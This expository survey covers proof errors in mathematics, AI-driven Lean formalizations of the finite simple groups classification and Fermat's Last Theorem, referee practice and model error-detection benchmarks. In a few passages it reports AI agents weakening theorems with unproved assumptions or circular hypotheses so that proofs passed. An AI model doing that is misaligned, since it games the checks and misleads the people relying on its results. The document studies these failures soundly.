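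FormaTheoria also gives a rare measurement of how serial a long proof is. Its last major result, the Bender–Suzuki theorem, depends on 30,298 theorems and definitions written for the project. The longest chain of dependencies among them has only 458 links, and half of the theorems and definitions rest on chains of at most two links, so much of the work could be done in parallel. But some stretches are narrow, including 19 successive levels with exactly one theorem or definition each. A single error there could delay everything at higher levels. A serious mistake in any of the 30,298 could still undermine the final theorem, however short the chains are.

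### What FormaTheoria found in the books

The project's human members supplied three books, and the system found twelve more sources it needed. Together they came to 1,037 pages. Nie and colleagues describe four distinct mistakes in them, along with some definitions that differed between authors.

One mistake was in a definition used to prove the odd order theorem. The proof supposes that a counterexample exists and sorts its largest proper subgroups into five types. Bender and Glauberman's definition of the first type requires part of a subgroup M to be cyclic, but the condition should apply to H, a smaller subgroup inside M. The agents repeatedly failed to prove a proposition from the printed definition, so the system referred the problem to a person, who worked out the intended condition from the book's proof.

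Peterfalvi's book has the same mistake. Comparing the two definitions would not have revealed it, because they agreed, as did the twenty logarithm tables that contained Vlacq's errors. The proof used the correct condition, so the mistake did not affect the theorem.

A mistake that looked more serious appeared in Bertram Huppert's *Endliche Gruppen I*, a standard textbook from 1967. It concerned Dickson's theorem, which lists the subgroups of PSL₂(pᶠ), where p is prime. One entry in the list describes groups built from pᵐ elements of a certain kind and a cyclic group of order t.

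- As printed, t must divide both (pᵐ − 1)/d and pᶠ − 1.
- In the corrected version, t must divide both pᵐ − 1 and (pᶠ − 1)/d.

For example, when p = 3, f = 2 and m = 1, the printed conditions require t to divide 1 and 8, so t can only be 1. The corrected conditions require t to divide 2 and 4, so t can also be 2, which gives a group of six elements. PSL₂(9) contains such a subgroup, but the printed list omits it. The subgroup exists because PSL₂(9) has the same structure as the group of even rearrangements of six objects. These include all six rearrangements of the first three objects, if one also swaps two of the others whenever necessary to make the total even. FormaTheoria's agents discovered the problem by finding counterexamples, and a person again identified the correction.

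The other two mistakes were smaller. A lemma in Peterfalvi's book omits the necessary assumption that a certain number is odd, although the number is odd where the book uses the lemma. A list in a proof by Graham Higman has one extra item at the end. The agents corrected both mistakes without human help.

Nie and colleagues found most of these automatic corrections by searching the system's logs afterwards, and they warn that they may have missed some, so the 1,037 pages contained at least four mistakes.

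### Axiom's formalization

Over 24 days in October 2026, Axiom's agents worked on formalizing the whole first-generation proof. Several dozen ran at a time, directed by engineers and mathematicians, and they produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 715 papers and books and about 2.05 million theorems and definitions. About 1.2 million lines came from the FormaTheoria project.

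The team began with a plan of 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, which the agents claimed one by one. 机器之心 describes an early problem in which agents made a theorem easier by adding an unproved assumption, so the proof was valid but didn't prove what the project needed. Axiom deleted tens of thousands of lines that rested on such assumptions. By 10 October the agents had proved that the Monster is simple, but on 13 October the project completed only one task. The engineers then divided the remaining problems into smaller ones and required agents to explain how the pieces would combine to prove the original result.

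The finished proof has no placeholders for missing steps and uses only Lean's standard axioms. The classification is therefore proved and no longer depends on every argument in the old papers being correct.

Many of those arguments were incorrect as printed, though most of the faults were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing conditions. Axiom also counts 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record that its team had to resolve. Two of them show how differently an error can affect the rest of a proof.

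### A false equality in the quasithin proof

One was in Aschbacher and Smith's work on quasithin groups, the long 2004 repair to the classification. A lemma stated that two quantities are always equal. The agents found a counterexample in SL₂(5), the group of 120 two-by-two matrices with determinant 1 and entries that are integers modulo 5. There, one quantity is 1 and the other is 2.

Replacing the equality with an inequality made the lemma true, but a later argument had used the equality. The team therefore had to extend an earlier part of the proof to cover the cases for which the inequality was not enough.

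The error had stood for 22 years in a 1,221-page work written to close the best-known gap in the classification. A repair is new mathematics and can contain new errors. If this one had noteworthy errors at the classification's average rate of one per 440 pages, it would contain about three.

### Walter's false step

The most substantial deviation concerned the *Unbalanced Group Theorem*, for which John Walter had published a proof in 1986. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook 2026) defines an unbalanced group as follows. For any group G, let O(G) be its largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements, where a *normal* subgroup is one by which the group can be divided to form a quotient group. G is unbalanced if it has an involution t, with centralizer C(t), for which O(C(t)) does not lie inside O(G).

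The 2,520 even rearrangements of seven objects form an unbalanced group. Let t swap objects 1 and 2, swap 3 and 4, and leave 5, 6 and 7 in place. The centralizer of t has 24 elements, and its odd part consists of the three rotations of 5, 6 and 7, including the one that moves nothing. But the whole group is simple, so its odd part contains only the rearrangement that moves nothing.

Odd parts like this make it harder to identify a group from its centralizers, so mathematicians wanted to know exactly when they can occur. In *Finite groups with small unbalancing 2-components*, Gilman and Solomon (1979) stated the expected answer as a conjecture and proved one of a chain of results leading to it. The conjecture says that the odd part always acts on a component of G related to a simple group from a short list: groups of Lie type over fields of odd size, alternating groups on an odd number of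 objects, and two individual groups.

Walter's proof relied on the claim that a particular family of groups has a property called *closure*. Roughly, this means that if an involution acts on a group in the family, the simple groups that appear in the centralizer also belong to the family. Axiom's agents found that this fails for PSL₂(49).

The elements of PSL₂(49) are two-by-two matrices with determinant 1, where a matrix and its negative count as the same element. Their entries are the 49 numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers modulo 7 and i² = −1. Changing i to −i in every entry turns one element of the group into another, and doing it twice changes nothing, so this operation is an involution. It leaves 336 of the group's 58,800 elements unchanged. These include the matrices whose entries contain no i, which form the simple group PSL₂(7). PSL₂(7) is not in Walter's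 family, so the closure claim is false.

This meant that Walter's proof was not valid as written, but it did not disprove the Unbalanced Group Theorem, just as Heawood's counterexample to Kempe's method did not disprove the four colour theorem. The fault had remained for forty years in the proof of a theorem that the classification depended on.

Axiom consulted Solomon and Richard Lyons, who had both worked on the classification for decades. A theory that Solomon developed in 1976 suggested another route, and the agents used it to prove a new theorem, "Preservation of simple tops". The theorem gives conditions under which the relevant simple group is still present when one passes between certain subgroups. Together with existing results, it was enough to prove the Unbalanced Group Theorem. A 35-page paper sets out the argument.

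After the formalization was finished, Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter argument that used methods from the first-generation proof and did not need the new theorem. Specialists in finite groups therefore already had the tools to repair Walter's proof, but had not used them because nobody had noticed anything wrong.

### One noteworthy deviation per 440 pages

The 34 noteworthy deviations in 15,000 pages amount to one in about 440 pages. If a page contains about 30 inferences, which is only a guess, that is one in about 13,000 inferences. That rate would be within the range nuclear engineers give for exceptionally good human performance, but it leaves out all the minor slips, so the real error rate per step was higher.

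The figure also depends on Axiom's judgment about what was noteworthy. The agents followed one route through the literature, while the 15,000 pages are an estimate for the whole proof. Some errors may therefore lie in passages the agents never needed. The agents may also have replaced a faulty argument with a correct one without recording the fault, as happened in FormaTheoria. The 34 deviations are best understood as places where the team, checking carefully, had to do more than fix a slip.

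The 34 serious errors do provide a test of Aschbacher's argument. If each had independently had a one in ten chance of being irreparable, the chance of repairing them all would have been less than 3%, so the true proportion of serious errors that are irreparable is probably below one in ten. But Aschbacher had also expected errors to be easy to correct, and the one in Walter's proof was first repaired with a new theorem, before anyone found a shorter way.

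These errors remained despite the large number of authors and decades of use. Mathematicians who cite a theorem usually rely on its statement without rechecking its proof. Because the Unbalanced Group Theorem is true, using it never led to a contradiction that would have exposed Walter's mistake. Lean's kernel required a valid argument for the step itself, so the agents could not complete it with the same mistake.

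FormaTheoria offers some evidence that the connections between papers are a weak point. Its agents had to revise 2.7% of the formal theorems and definitions in the parts examined because these did not fit with others or could not be proved as written. In the two sections of Peterfalvi's book that relied most on other sections, the share was nearly 9%. Many of these revisions corrected the agents' own translations or reconciled different conventions, so the percentages do not measure errors in the book.

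### The definitions behind the final statement

The formal statement could still differ from the intended theorem. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has done much to promote Lean, raises this possibility in a post on his Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The file with the statement draws on over 250,000 lines of an AI-generated library, of which about 5,600 contain the relevant definitions. These include definitions of the sporadic groups, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those carefully. By comparison, a reader of Gonthier's proof of the four colour theorem needs to check about 230 lines.

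Buzzard considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the definitions are right. The formal theorem is that every finite simple group is isomorphic to (has the same structure as) one on the list. If the definition of the Monster accidentally described some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and a sound kernel would not accept a proof of it.

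This protects against definitions that are too narrow, but not against ones that are too broad. If the definition of a family accidentally included extra groups, the list could still cover every simple group, but the theorem would be weaker than mathematicians wanted. In the extreme case, a family that included all simple groups would make the theorem trivial. The proof's length and difficulty make that extreme very unlikely, but they do not rule out a smaller error of the same kind.

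FormaTheoria's agents made a comparable mistake in translating one of Peterfalvi's theorems. They put its conclusions among its assumptions, so the proof was trivial and Lean accepted it. The mistake came to light only when the agents tried to use the theorem later and could not supply its assumptions without first proving its intended conclusions. Later use cannot expose such a mistake in the final statement, because no later step in the proof depends on it.

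A formal proof can be checked against a statement that someone else has written. In July 2026 the Lean community's evaluation project accepted Ishida's proof of the odd order theorem after checking it against a statement the project had written independently. This was fairly easy to arrange because the theorem needs only standard definitions. The classification needs definitions of all 26 sporadic groups and the families of Lie type. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) had already given a version of the statement in Lean, without the proof.

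In *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, Höhn (2026) constructed 15 of the sporadic groups from codes, lattices and other mathematical objects, and proved their sizes and that they are simple. A formal proof that these groups match the ones in Axiom's statement would be a good check on 15 of its definitions. The other 11 sporadic groups, including the Monster, would still need a separate check.

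## What referees catch in ordinary mathematical papers

Some errors in the papers behind the classification lasted forty years, even though group theorists were using those papers. Most mathematical papers get much less attention. A journal usually sends a submission to a single *referee*, an expert who reads it before publication, and few other people may ever go through the argument in detail.

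### How a referee reads a paper

*Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) draws on 95 interviews, 87 of them with journal editors, and about 100 referee reports. The interviewees usually spent eight to ten hours on a paper, though one thought 50 hours was not unusual and another had once spent six weeks doing nothing else. Nine hours on a 20-page paper is 27 minutes a page. If a page contains about 30 inferences, which is again only a guess, the referee has less than a minute for each.

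Referees rarely read line by line. They look for the outline of the proof, decide which steps they could carry out themselves with standard techniques, and concentrate on the rest. One interviewee would open a 70-page paper on a well-known problem at page 37, knowing from experience that the difficulty had to be there. Another had read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully and simply believed the second. Referees also look closely at results that seem too strong for the methods used, and at passages where the writing suddenly becomes careless.

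Concentrating on a few hard steps is a good way to spend nine hours if most of the risk lies in them. But it leaves the easy-looking steps almost untested, and an author's remaining mistakes are often there, because the author thought those steps were obvious too.

Referees seldom find a mistake that ruins a paper. More often they report a gap, where they can't see how one line leads to the next. Mathematicians leave out many details on purpose, since a proof with every step written out would be too long to follow. Andersen (2020), in *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, concludes from interviews with mathematicians that refereeing limits some kinds of intentional gap. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, use the philosopher Don Fallis's distinction between gaps whose details the author has worked out and gaps whose details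 nobody has. The phrase "it is easy to see that" may stand in for the missing details in both cases.

When a referee gets stuck, the author can usually supply the missing argument, but occasionally discovers that there isn't one and withdraws the paper. Some disputes are never resolved. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees spent several weeks with a colleague checking a paper they both thought was wrong, without finding a mistake.

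Referees also take the author's reputation into account, at least within the author's usual field. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* reports a small experiment in which nine participants judged identical arguments differently depending on whether the researchers attributed them to a mathematician or to an undergraduate. Trusting good authors saves time, but it means their mistakes get less scrutiny.

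The most prestigious journals check correctness last. They ask senior experts for "quick opinions" on a paper's importance, as Greiffenhagen (2023) describes, and send it for a full check only if the answers are favourable. A rejection from such a journal is therefore not necessarily evidence of an error in the proof.

Editors know that referees' checking is uneven. Geist and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 27 editors and got 13 replies. Of the 11 who answered a question about proofs, six wanted referees to check every proof in detail and five wanted only some checked. One of the six added that in practice they were happy if referees checked only some. On average, the editors thought that 52.3% of referees did a good job of checking correctness, with averages of 61.3% at top journals and 42.5% at mid-ranked ones. These figures are the opinions of a few people, and they don't measure the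 share of errors that referees catch.

### When mathematicians disagree about a proof

Even careful readers can disagree about whether an argument is a proof. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether a purported proof from undergraduate calculus was valid, and the participants disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, and the people who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Most of those who accepted it did not change their minds after reading an objection that other mathematicians had raised, so they had not simply overlooked the problem.

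That argument may have been an unusually borderline case. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians whether five arguments were valid. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but largely agreed that the more typical proofs were valid. Neither experiment tested whether people can find a hidden mistake in a long paper, which is the harder part of a referee's job.

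Geist and colleagues compared how often referees agree in different fields, using kappa, a statistic that is 0 if two referees agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.78 for a mathematics conference, between 0.20 and 0.56 for seven conferences in theoretical computer science, and 0.13 on average for two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences. Referees in mathematics thus seem to apply similar standards, but their agreement doesn't show that they are right, since two referees who skip the same plausible lemma will also agree.

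### Estimates of how many papers contain errors

An editor of *Mathematical Reviews* once remarked, partly in jest, that half of all printed mathematics papers are flawed. In 1935 Maurice Lecat published a list of about 500 errors by 330 mathematicians, but calculating an error rate would also require a count of the correct results.

Joseph Grcar's *Errors and Corrections in Mathematics Literature* (2013) took a more systematic approach and counted the corrections that journals had published. Such a count includes few false positives, because authors rarely publish corrections to work that was right. But it leaves out errors that nobody noticed, that the author never corrected, or that the author corrected only in a later paper. If readers noticed half of all errors and journals printed corrections for half of those, the count would include only a quarter of them. It would also make a field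 that corrects its mistakes conscientiously look more error-prone than one that ignores them.

Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, used language models to look for errors in papers on arXiv, a server where mathematicians post their work, usually before publication. The system compares a paper's argument with one that the model produces, and gives a verdict on both. Rivin says the survey covered over 65,000 papers, but the five fields with published results add up to 48,996.

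| Field | Papers | Flagged as wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and overview | 403 | 55 | 13.6% |
| Dynamical systems | 20,666 | 2,347 | 11.4% |
| Numerical analysis | 23,761 | 2,271 | 9.6% |
| Category theory | 3,720 | 228 | 6.1% |
| Geometric topology | 446 | 16 | 3.6% |

Rivin does not report having specialists check a sample of the flags, so the share of false alarms is unknown. Even if the system wrongly flagged only one sound paper in 20, nearly half the flags would be false alarms at an overall flag rate of 10%.

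The published examples raise doubts about the system. It flagged seven papers by Leonhard Euler, but in four of those cases the model's own argument was also judged wrong. In one, the model's counterexample was the sequence of exponents 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and so on. Its argument relied on the gaps between them growing without limit, but they alternate between 1 and 2. Some of the mistakes in the papers may not be Euler's, since the arXiv versions are modern translations and transcriptions.

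In a later blog post, Rivin (2026) wrote that when a mathematical problem is badly posed, leading models tend to silently fill in what is missing and then give a confident wrong answer. This could produce false flags, because research papers often leave conventions unstated, and a model that guesses the wrong one may reject a correct theorem. The differences between fields could therefore partly reflect how easily a model can follow their papers.

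*To Err Is Human* (2025) does give a figure for false alarms, though for papers about AI rather than mathematics. Human experts confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes that a model had reported in 60 papers, or 83%. Most were minor and did not affect the papers' main conclusions. The experts confirmed over four mistakes per paper on average, whereas Rivin's system flagged only one paper in ten, probably mainly because the AI study counted small mistakes that Rivin's system ignored.

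The most carefully checked estimate comes from a much smaller sample. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) states the main results of 50 papers in Lean, without the proofs. The papers all appeared since 2020 in the *Annals*, whose referees are among the most careful in mathematics. The team reviewed every formal statement by hand, then ran two AI models on each one to look for discrepancies, and checked what the models reported. In seven of the 50 papers, the models found that the theorem was false as stated because it lacked an assumption.

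Almost all of these omissions were trivial. One theorem is missing the assumption that a certain set is non-empty. Another gives a multiple of log ℓ as an upper bound for a positive number, which is impossible when ℓ = 1 because log 1 is zero.

A theorem by Manjul Bhargava omits the condition that the degree n must be at least 3, and the omission is easy to miss. The theorem is about polynomials of degree n that start with xⁿ and whose other coefficients are whole numbers between −H and H. Its claim is that the number of them whose roots have less symmetry than usual is at most a constant times H^(n−1). This fails for n = 2, where the polynomials with less symmetry are the quadratics that factor, such as x² + 3x + 2 = (x + 1)(x + 2). Their number grows like H log H, which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of H.

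The team had already found slips in two other papers by hand, including a "least" that should have been "greatest". In total, nine of the 50 papers had a fault in the statement of a main result or in a definition it used. The models also found mistakes in 11 of the team's own formal statements after the review by hand, so stating a theorem exactly is evidently difficult even for people focused only on that task.

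On a five-level scale of how hard a theorem is to state in Lean, 47 of the 50 theorems came from the two easiest levels and none from the two hardest. A theorem that needs more definitions has more places for an error, so the rate for the whole journal may be higher than 14%. The dataset does not test the printed proofs, but by 2 October 2026, AI systems had produced formal proofs of 40 of the corrected theorems. Those 40 are therefore true, even if some of their published proofs contain mistakes.

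None of these figures can be converted into any of the others, because they count different things:

| Source | What it counts | How anyone confirmed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivin | Papers that a model judged wrong | No figures given | 10% of 48,996 papers |
| *To Err Is Human* | Mistakes of any size | Human experts | 263 in 60 AI papers |
| Browning and colleagues | Main theorems that are false as printed | Review by the team | 7 of 50 papers |

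The same problem arises with the famous proofs, since the count of corrections for the Kepler conjecture includes misprints and Axiom's count for the classification leaves them out. None of these counts measures the share of published theorems that are false in a way that matters. The *Annals* dataset suggests that this share is much lower than 14% for the best journals, since a competent reader could repair each of the seven statements in a line.

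### Errors that outlasted acceptance

Greiffenhagen's interviewees thought that people usually find mistakes when they try to use a result, and that the author finds them most often. One had withdrawn a paper from *Inventiones Mathematicae*, a leading journal, after finding in the printer's proofs a serious mistake that the referee had missed. The theorem was true, and someone else proved it two years later.

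*A Replication Crisis in Mathematics?* discusses a 2014 letter in which Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, described two of his own errors. One was in a key lemma of a paper from the early 1990s. Several groups studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own work without noticing the error. In 1999 and 2000, Voevodsky lectured on the subject while Pierre Deligne, another Fields medallist, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof was wrong and that the lemma could not be saved as stated. A weaker and more complicated lemma was enough for every application.

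The other error was fatal to a theorem that Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published around 1990 about algebraic structures that describe the shapes of spaces. In 1998, Carlos Simpson argued that the theorem could not be true, but he did not identify the faulty step. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky kept believing the theorem until 2013.

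Having a second author did not help here, because the two had talked each other out of the right answer. Voevodsky blamed the wider system of trust. He wrote that hardly anyone goes through the details of a technical argument if it comes from a trusted author, is hard to check, and resembles others known to be right.

### The gap in Wiles's proof

Refereeing can work very well when a proof is important enough. In June 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. Nick Katz, one of the referees, spent that summer working through part of the manuscript with a colleague and emailing questions to Wiles, often daily. Wiles easily answered nearly all of them, but one exposed what Greiffenhagen, quoting Simon Singh's history of the theorem, calls "a fundamental flaw".

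The flaw was in a step that bounded the size of a Selmer group, an algebraic object. Wiles had extended a recent method for finding such bounds, and the extension was incomplete. He spent about a year trying to repair it, later with his former student Richard Taylor. In September 1994 he got around it by returning to an approach he had abandoned, and the corrected proof appeared in the *Annals* in 1995.

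Katz had missed the same gap earlier that year, while listening to Wiles explain the proof in a lecture course. A listener has to keep up with the speaker and tends to accept each step, whereas a reader can stop at a line until it makes sense. Appel's sessions with his referee Mayer carried a similar risk.

A summer of full-time work is perhaps 500 hours, about fifty times what referees spend on most papers. Effort alone does not guarantee a verdict, as the twelve referees of the Kepler conjecture proof found, but Katz had a proof that one person could follow and an author who answered questions every day.

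### More papers than referees can read

Editors were already complaining of "too many papers, not enough referees" before language models could write mathematics. According to *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report on a family of language models from a university in Abu Dhabi, arXiv received 284,486 new papers in all subjects in 2025, 53% more than in 2022. Submissions in the first nine months of 2026 were up another 30%.

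The strain on referees is clearest in theoretical computer science. In November 2026, STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, listed 1,665 submissions for its 2027 edition, up from about 800 for each of the previous two. Conferences in this field typically give each paper to three or four committee members, and at three reports per paper STOC would need about 5,000. The members have three or four weeks to write their reports or find others to do it. Geist and colleagues note that referees may openly admit in their reports that they did not check the details.

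The programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Its experimental rules limit each person to five submissions, which are public and carry the authors' names. Each submission must include a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

Referees have always relied on authors to understand their own proofs, and these rules are an attempt to restore that. All of Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that the main responsibility for correctness lies with the author, who knows the argument far better than anyone else. A referee can skip the routine steps because the author has presumably worked through them. If a model wrote the proof and no author understands it, perhaps nobody has worked through them. A video can show that an author understands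 the main ideas, but not that every lemma is right.

arXiv has a harsher rule for papers whose authors plainly did not check what a model wrote. They face a one-year ban, The Aperiodical reports, and after that arXiv will accept their papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference has done so.

Readers, like referees, are scarce. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of AI-written mathematical papers, some with Lean proofs. A month later the set theorist Asaf Karagila wrote in *Blog posts from 2026* that most of the mathematicians he had talked to were in no particular hurry to read them. Many editors count on people to read an important paper and find its mistakes by using it. The lack of readers removes that safeguard, though this matters less for results with formal proofs, since Lean has checked the steps.

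### How well models find errors

Models may also help with the checking. Testing this requires papers with known errors, and the best source is papers whose authors later corrected a specific mistake. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) collected 100 of these from arXiv and gave models the faulty versions. Even with eight attempts per paper, both methods it compared missed roughly 40% of the known errors. They also reported several problems per paper that matched no known error.

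*K2-Horizon* introduces a larger test called MathErrataBench, with 717 known issues in 200 preprints, mainly in numerical analysis. Most of the issues come from authors' later corrections. The test excludes typos but includes claims stronger than what the proof establishes. In one example, a theorem states that an error shrinks in proportion to h⁴, where h is the step size, but expanding the formula gives only h³. Halving h therefore cuts the error by a factor of eight instead of sixteen.

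| Model | All 717 issues | 47 serious issues | Papers with every issue found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.4% | 95.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 83.0% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.8% | 80.9% | 24.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51.9% | 78.7% | 16.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.5% | 89.4% | 17.0% |

GPT-6 Astra found 45 of the 47 serious issues, those that nobody can fully repair without an essentially new proof or a major loss to the result, with one attempt per paper. There are no scores for human referees on the same papers, but 96% is far better than the 60% that people achieved in the spreadsheet experiments. On average, the models found 53% of broken proof steps but only 35% of overclaims in the text.

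The test may somewhat overstate the models' ability to find errors. It includes mainly errors that someone has already noticed, and those that everyone has missed are probably harder to find. Some models' training data may also have included the corrected versions.

Using several models helps less than their separate scores suggest. If the 11 models in the test had missed issues independently, the chance of all of them missing a given issue would be about one in 1,200, and we would expect them all to miss fewer than one of the 717 issues. They all missed 72. Some issues are harder than others, and models trained on similar material may also tend to miss the same ones. Most of the 72 were minor, but one was serious.

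False alarms are the other difficulty, and the scores don't penalize them. GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 issues per paper, while the other models reported between two and seven. Its roughly 3,000 reports covered 555 known issues. Many of the rest could be real mistakes that went uncorrected, but a referee would have to check each report. At ten minutes each, that would take two and a half hours per paper, about a quarter of the time referees now spend.

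## Proofs checked by computer, and how that check can fail

A referee who gets fifteen reported problems from a language model still has to work out which are real. A proof assistant leaves no such doubt about a step, because its kernel accepts or rejects each one by fixed rules. The obstacle used to be the labor of formalizing a proof, which took about 20 work-years for the Kepler conjecture. In 2026 AI systems began to do such work in days, and they now write formal proofs faster than anyone can read them.

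### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. According to *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents worked on it for eleven days in August and wrote 13 million lines of code. That is over five times the size of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, whose contributors review each other's work. The agents proved about 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses about 29,500 of them. The original proof, published in 1995, is 129 pages long, but the agents also had to formalize much of the earlier work it relies on.

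People occasionally suggested priorities. According to Anthropic's longer account, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, they wrote no mathematics, and their only line of Lean was the statement of the theorem.

The agents followed Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor's 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument. A solution of aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ would give an elliptic curve, called a Frey curve, with very unusual properties. Wiles's method shows that this curve must be *modular*, meaning it corresponds to a highly symmetric function called a modular form. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then turns that form into one of a particular kind, but no such form exists.

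The agents shared the work through a platform that checked each theorem separately. An agent could prove one theorem by assuming others that nobody had proved yet. This let many agents work at once, but separate checks could miss a circular argument, in which two theorems each rely on the other. So after the last theorem was marked as proved, Anthropic's team recompiled everything outside the platform as a single Lean project.

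The agents also checked that statements were true before anyone tried to prove them, and caught several that were false. One false lemma relied on a cancellation that is not always allowed. For example, doubling 10° and doubling 190° both give 20°, so two angles with the same double need not be equal. A Claude agent approved the lemma, but another agent objected. Claude had made and noticed a similar mistake less than three hours earlier, so the agents may have been prone to it. Lean would never have accepted a proof of the false lemma, so the objection saved effort but was not needed to keep the final proof correct.

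Justin Asher then used AI agents to compare selected parts of the code with the published papers in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (2026). One agent looked for differences, and a second checked the first agent's report. The code follows the classical strategy, but many of its intermediate results differ from the published ones. For example, the 1995 exposition defines a modular curve by its geometric relation to certain other curves. The Lean definition requires a modular form whose coefficients match numbers obtained by counting the curve's points modulo each suitable prime. Asher did not find a formal proof connecting the two definitions. None of the differences turned out to be a mathematical error in the code or the papers.

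Several famous theorems, including Ribet's, appear only in the special cases that the proof needs. The project's documentation warns readers not to cite them as formalizations of the general theorems. This does not weaken Fermat's Last Theorem, because its statement involves only positive whole numbers, addition, powers and equality. If an intermediate result had been too weak, the agents could not have finished the proof.

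Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalize the theorem, compiled the code and confirmed that the proof checks. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he writes that the work adds essentially nothing mathematically, since he was already 99.9% sure of the proof and the agents followed the early literature faithfully. By contrast, Axiom had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations in the papers on the classification of finite simple groups. Far more people have closely studied Wiles's proof than Walter's, which may explain much of the difference.

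### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers by one of its models on 372 open problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. None of the three had Lean code.

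Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that another 14 papers had needed repairs by 10 October. They point out that such repairs are normal in research mathematics. The total of 17 is only 2.4% of the 722 papers, but four days is very little time for anyone to read that many, so the percentage is weak evidence of how many errors they contain.

Two months before the release, Boldt (2026) argued in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* that anyone who reports a proof found by a language model should also supply a formal proof. Models often make subtle mistakes, and Boldt thinks people who report such proofs should face a higher burden of proof because they have done less of the work. Buzzard estimated on Xena that about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with some Lean code.

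Even then, the code may not cover the main result. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, Buzzard found about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, and Buzzard's impression is that it published the papers before some of the formalizations were finished.

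### What "checked in Lean" requires

Buzzard's post gives four questions to ask before treating a theorem as true because Lean has checked it. The table lists them as conditions.

| Condition | What happens if it fails | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement matches the intended theorem | The code proves something else | Read the statement and every definition it uses |
| The code compiles | There is no proof | Run Lean on the whole project |
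| The proof uses no extra assumptions | The code may assume what it should prove | Ask Lean to list the axioms |
| The kernel is sound | The code may prove something false | Run a separately written checker |

As of November 2026, people had not run all these tests on many of OpenAI's papers. Buzzard had no reason to expect failures, but the tests take work.

Compiling the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took more memory than Buzzard's computer had, and he refused to say anything about the proof until Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He ran the code in a sandbox, since a program written by an AI system could in theory delete his files.

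### Statements that mean something else

Buzzard gives a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful, but would reject any proof of it because it is false.

A formal statement can also be true but weaker than it looks. In an example from *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026), a library defines "IsPrime" to mean a prime number greater than 3. Lean can then correctly prove that every such number leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6. A reader who assumes that "IsPrime" covers all primes will believe the result does too, although 2 and 3 are exceptions.

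Trying to prove a statement usually exposes a mistake like Buzzard's zero, because the attempt keeps failing or turns up the counterexample. It does not expose a mistake like the one in "IsPrime", since the extra condition only makes the theorem easier to prove. Rewarding an AI system for finished proofs does not encourage it to report that a theorem was suspiciously easy to prove.

Unsolved problems are especially vulnerable to misformalization, because nobody has a proof to test the formal statement with. Browning and colleagues report that Formal Conjectures, a large collection, had 3,604 formal statements in October 2026, and that its maintainers had accepted 511 corrections of misformalizations. That is about one correction for every seven statements, though some statements may have needed more than one. If a system "disproves" an open conjecture by setting a variable to zero, it has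 probably found a misformalization.

Experts make these mistakes too, as the AI audits of the *Annals* statements showed. Nobody has found another mistake since Browning and colleagues released the corrected statements in August, and AI systems have proved most of those statements. This is encouraging, but proving a statement would not reveal that it is too weak.

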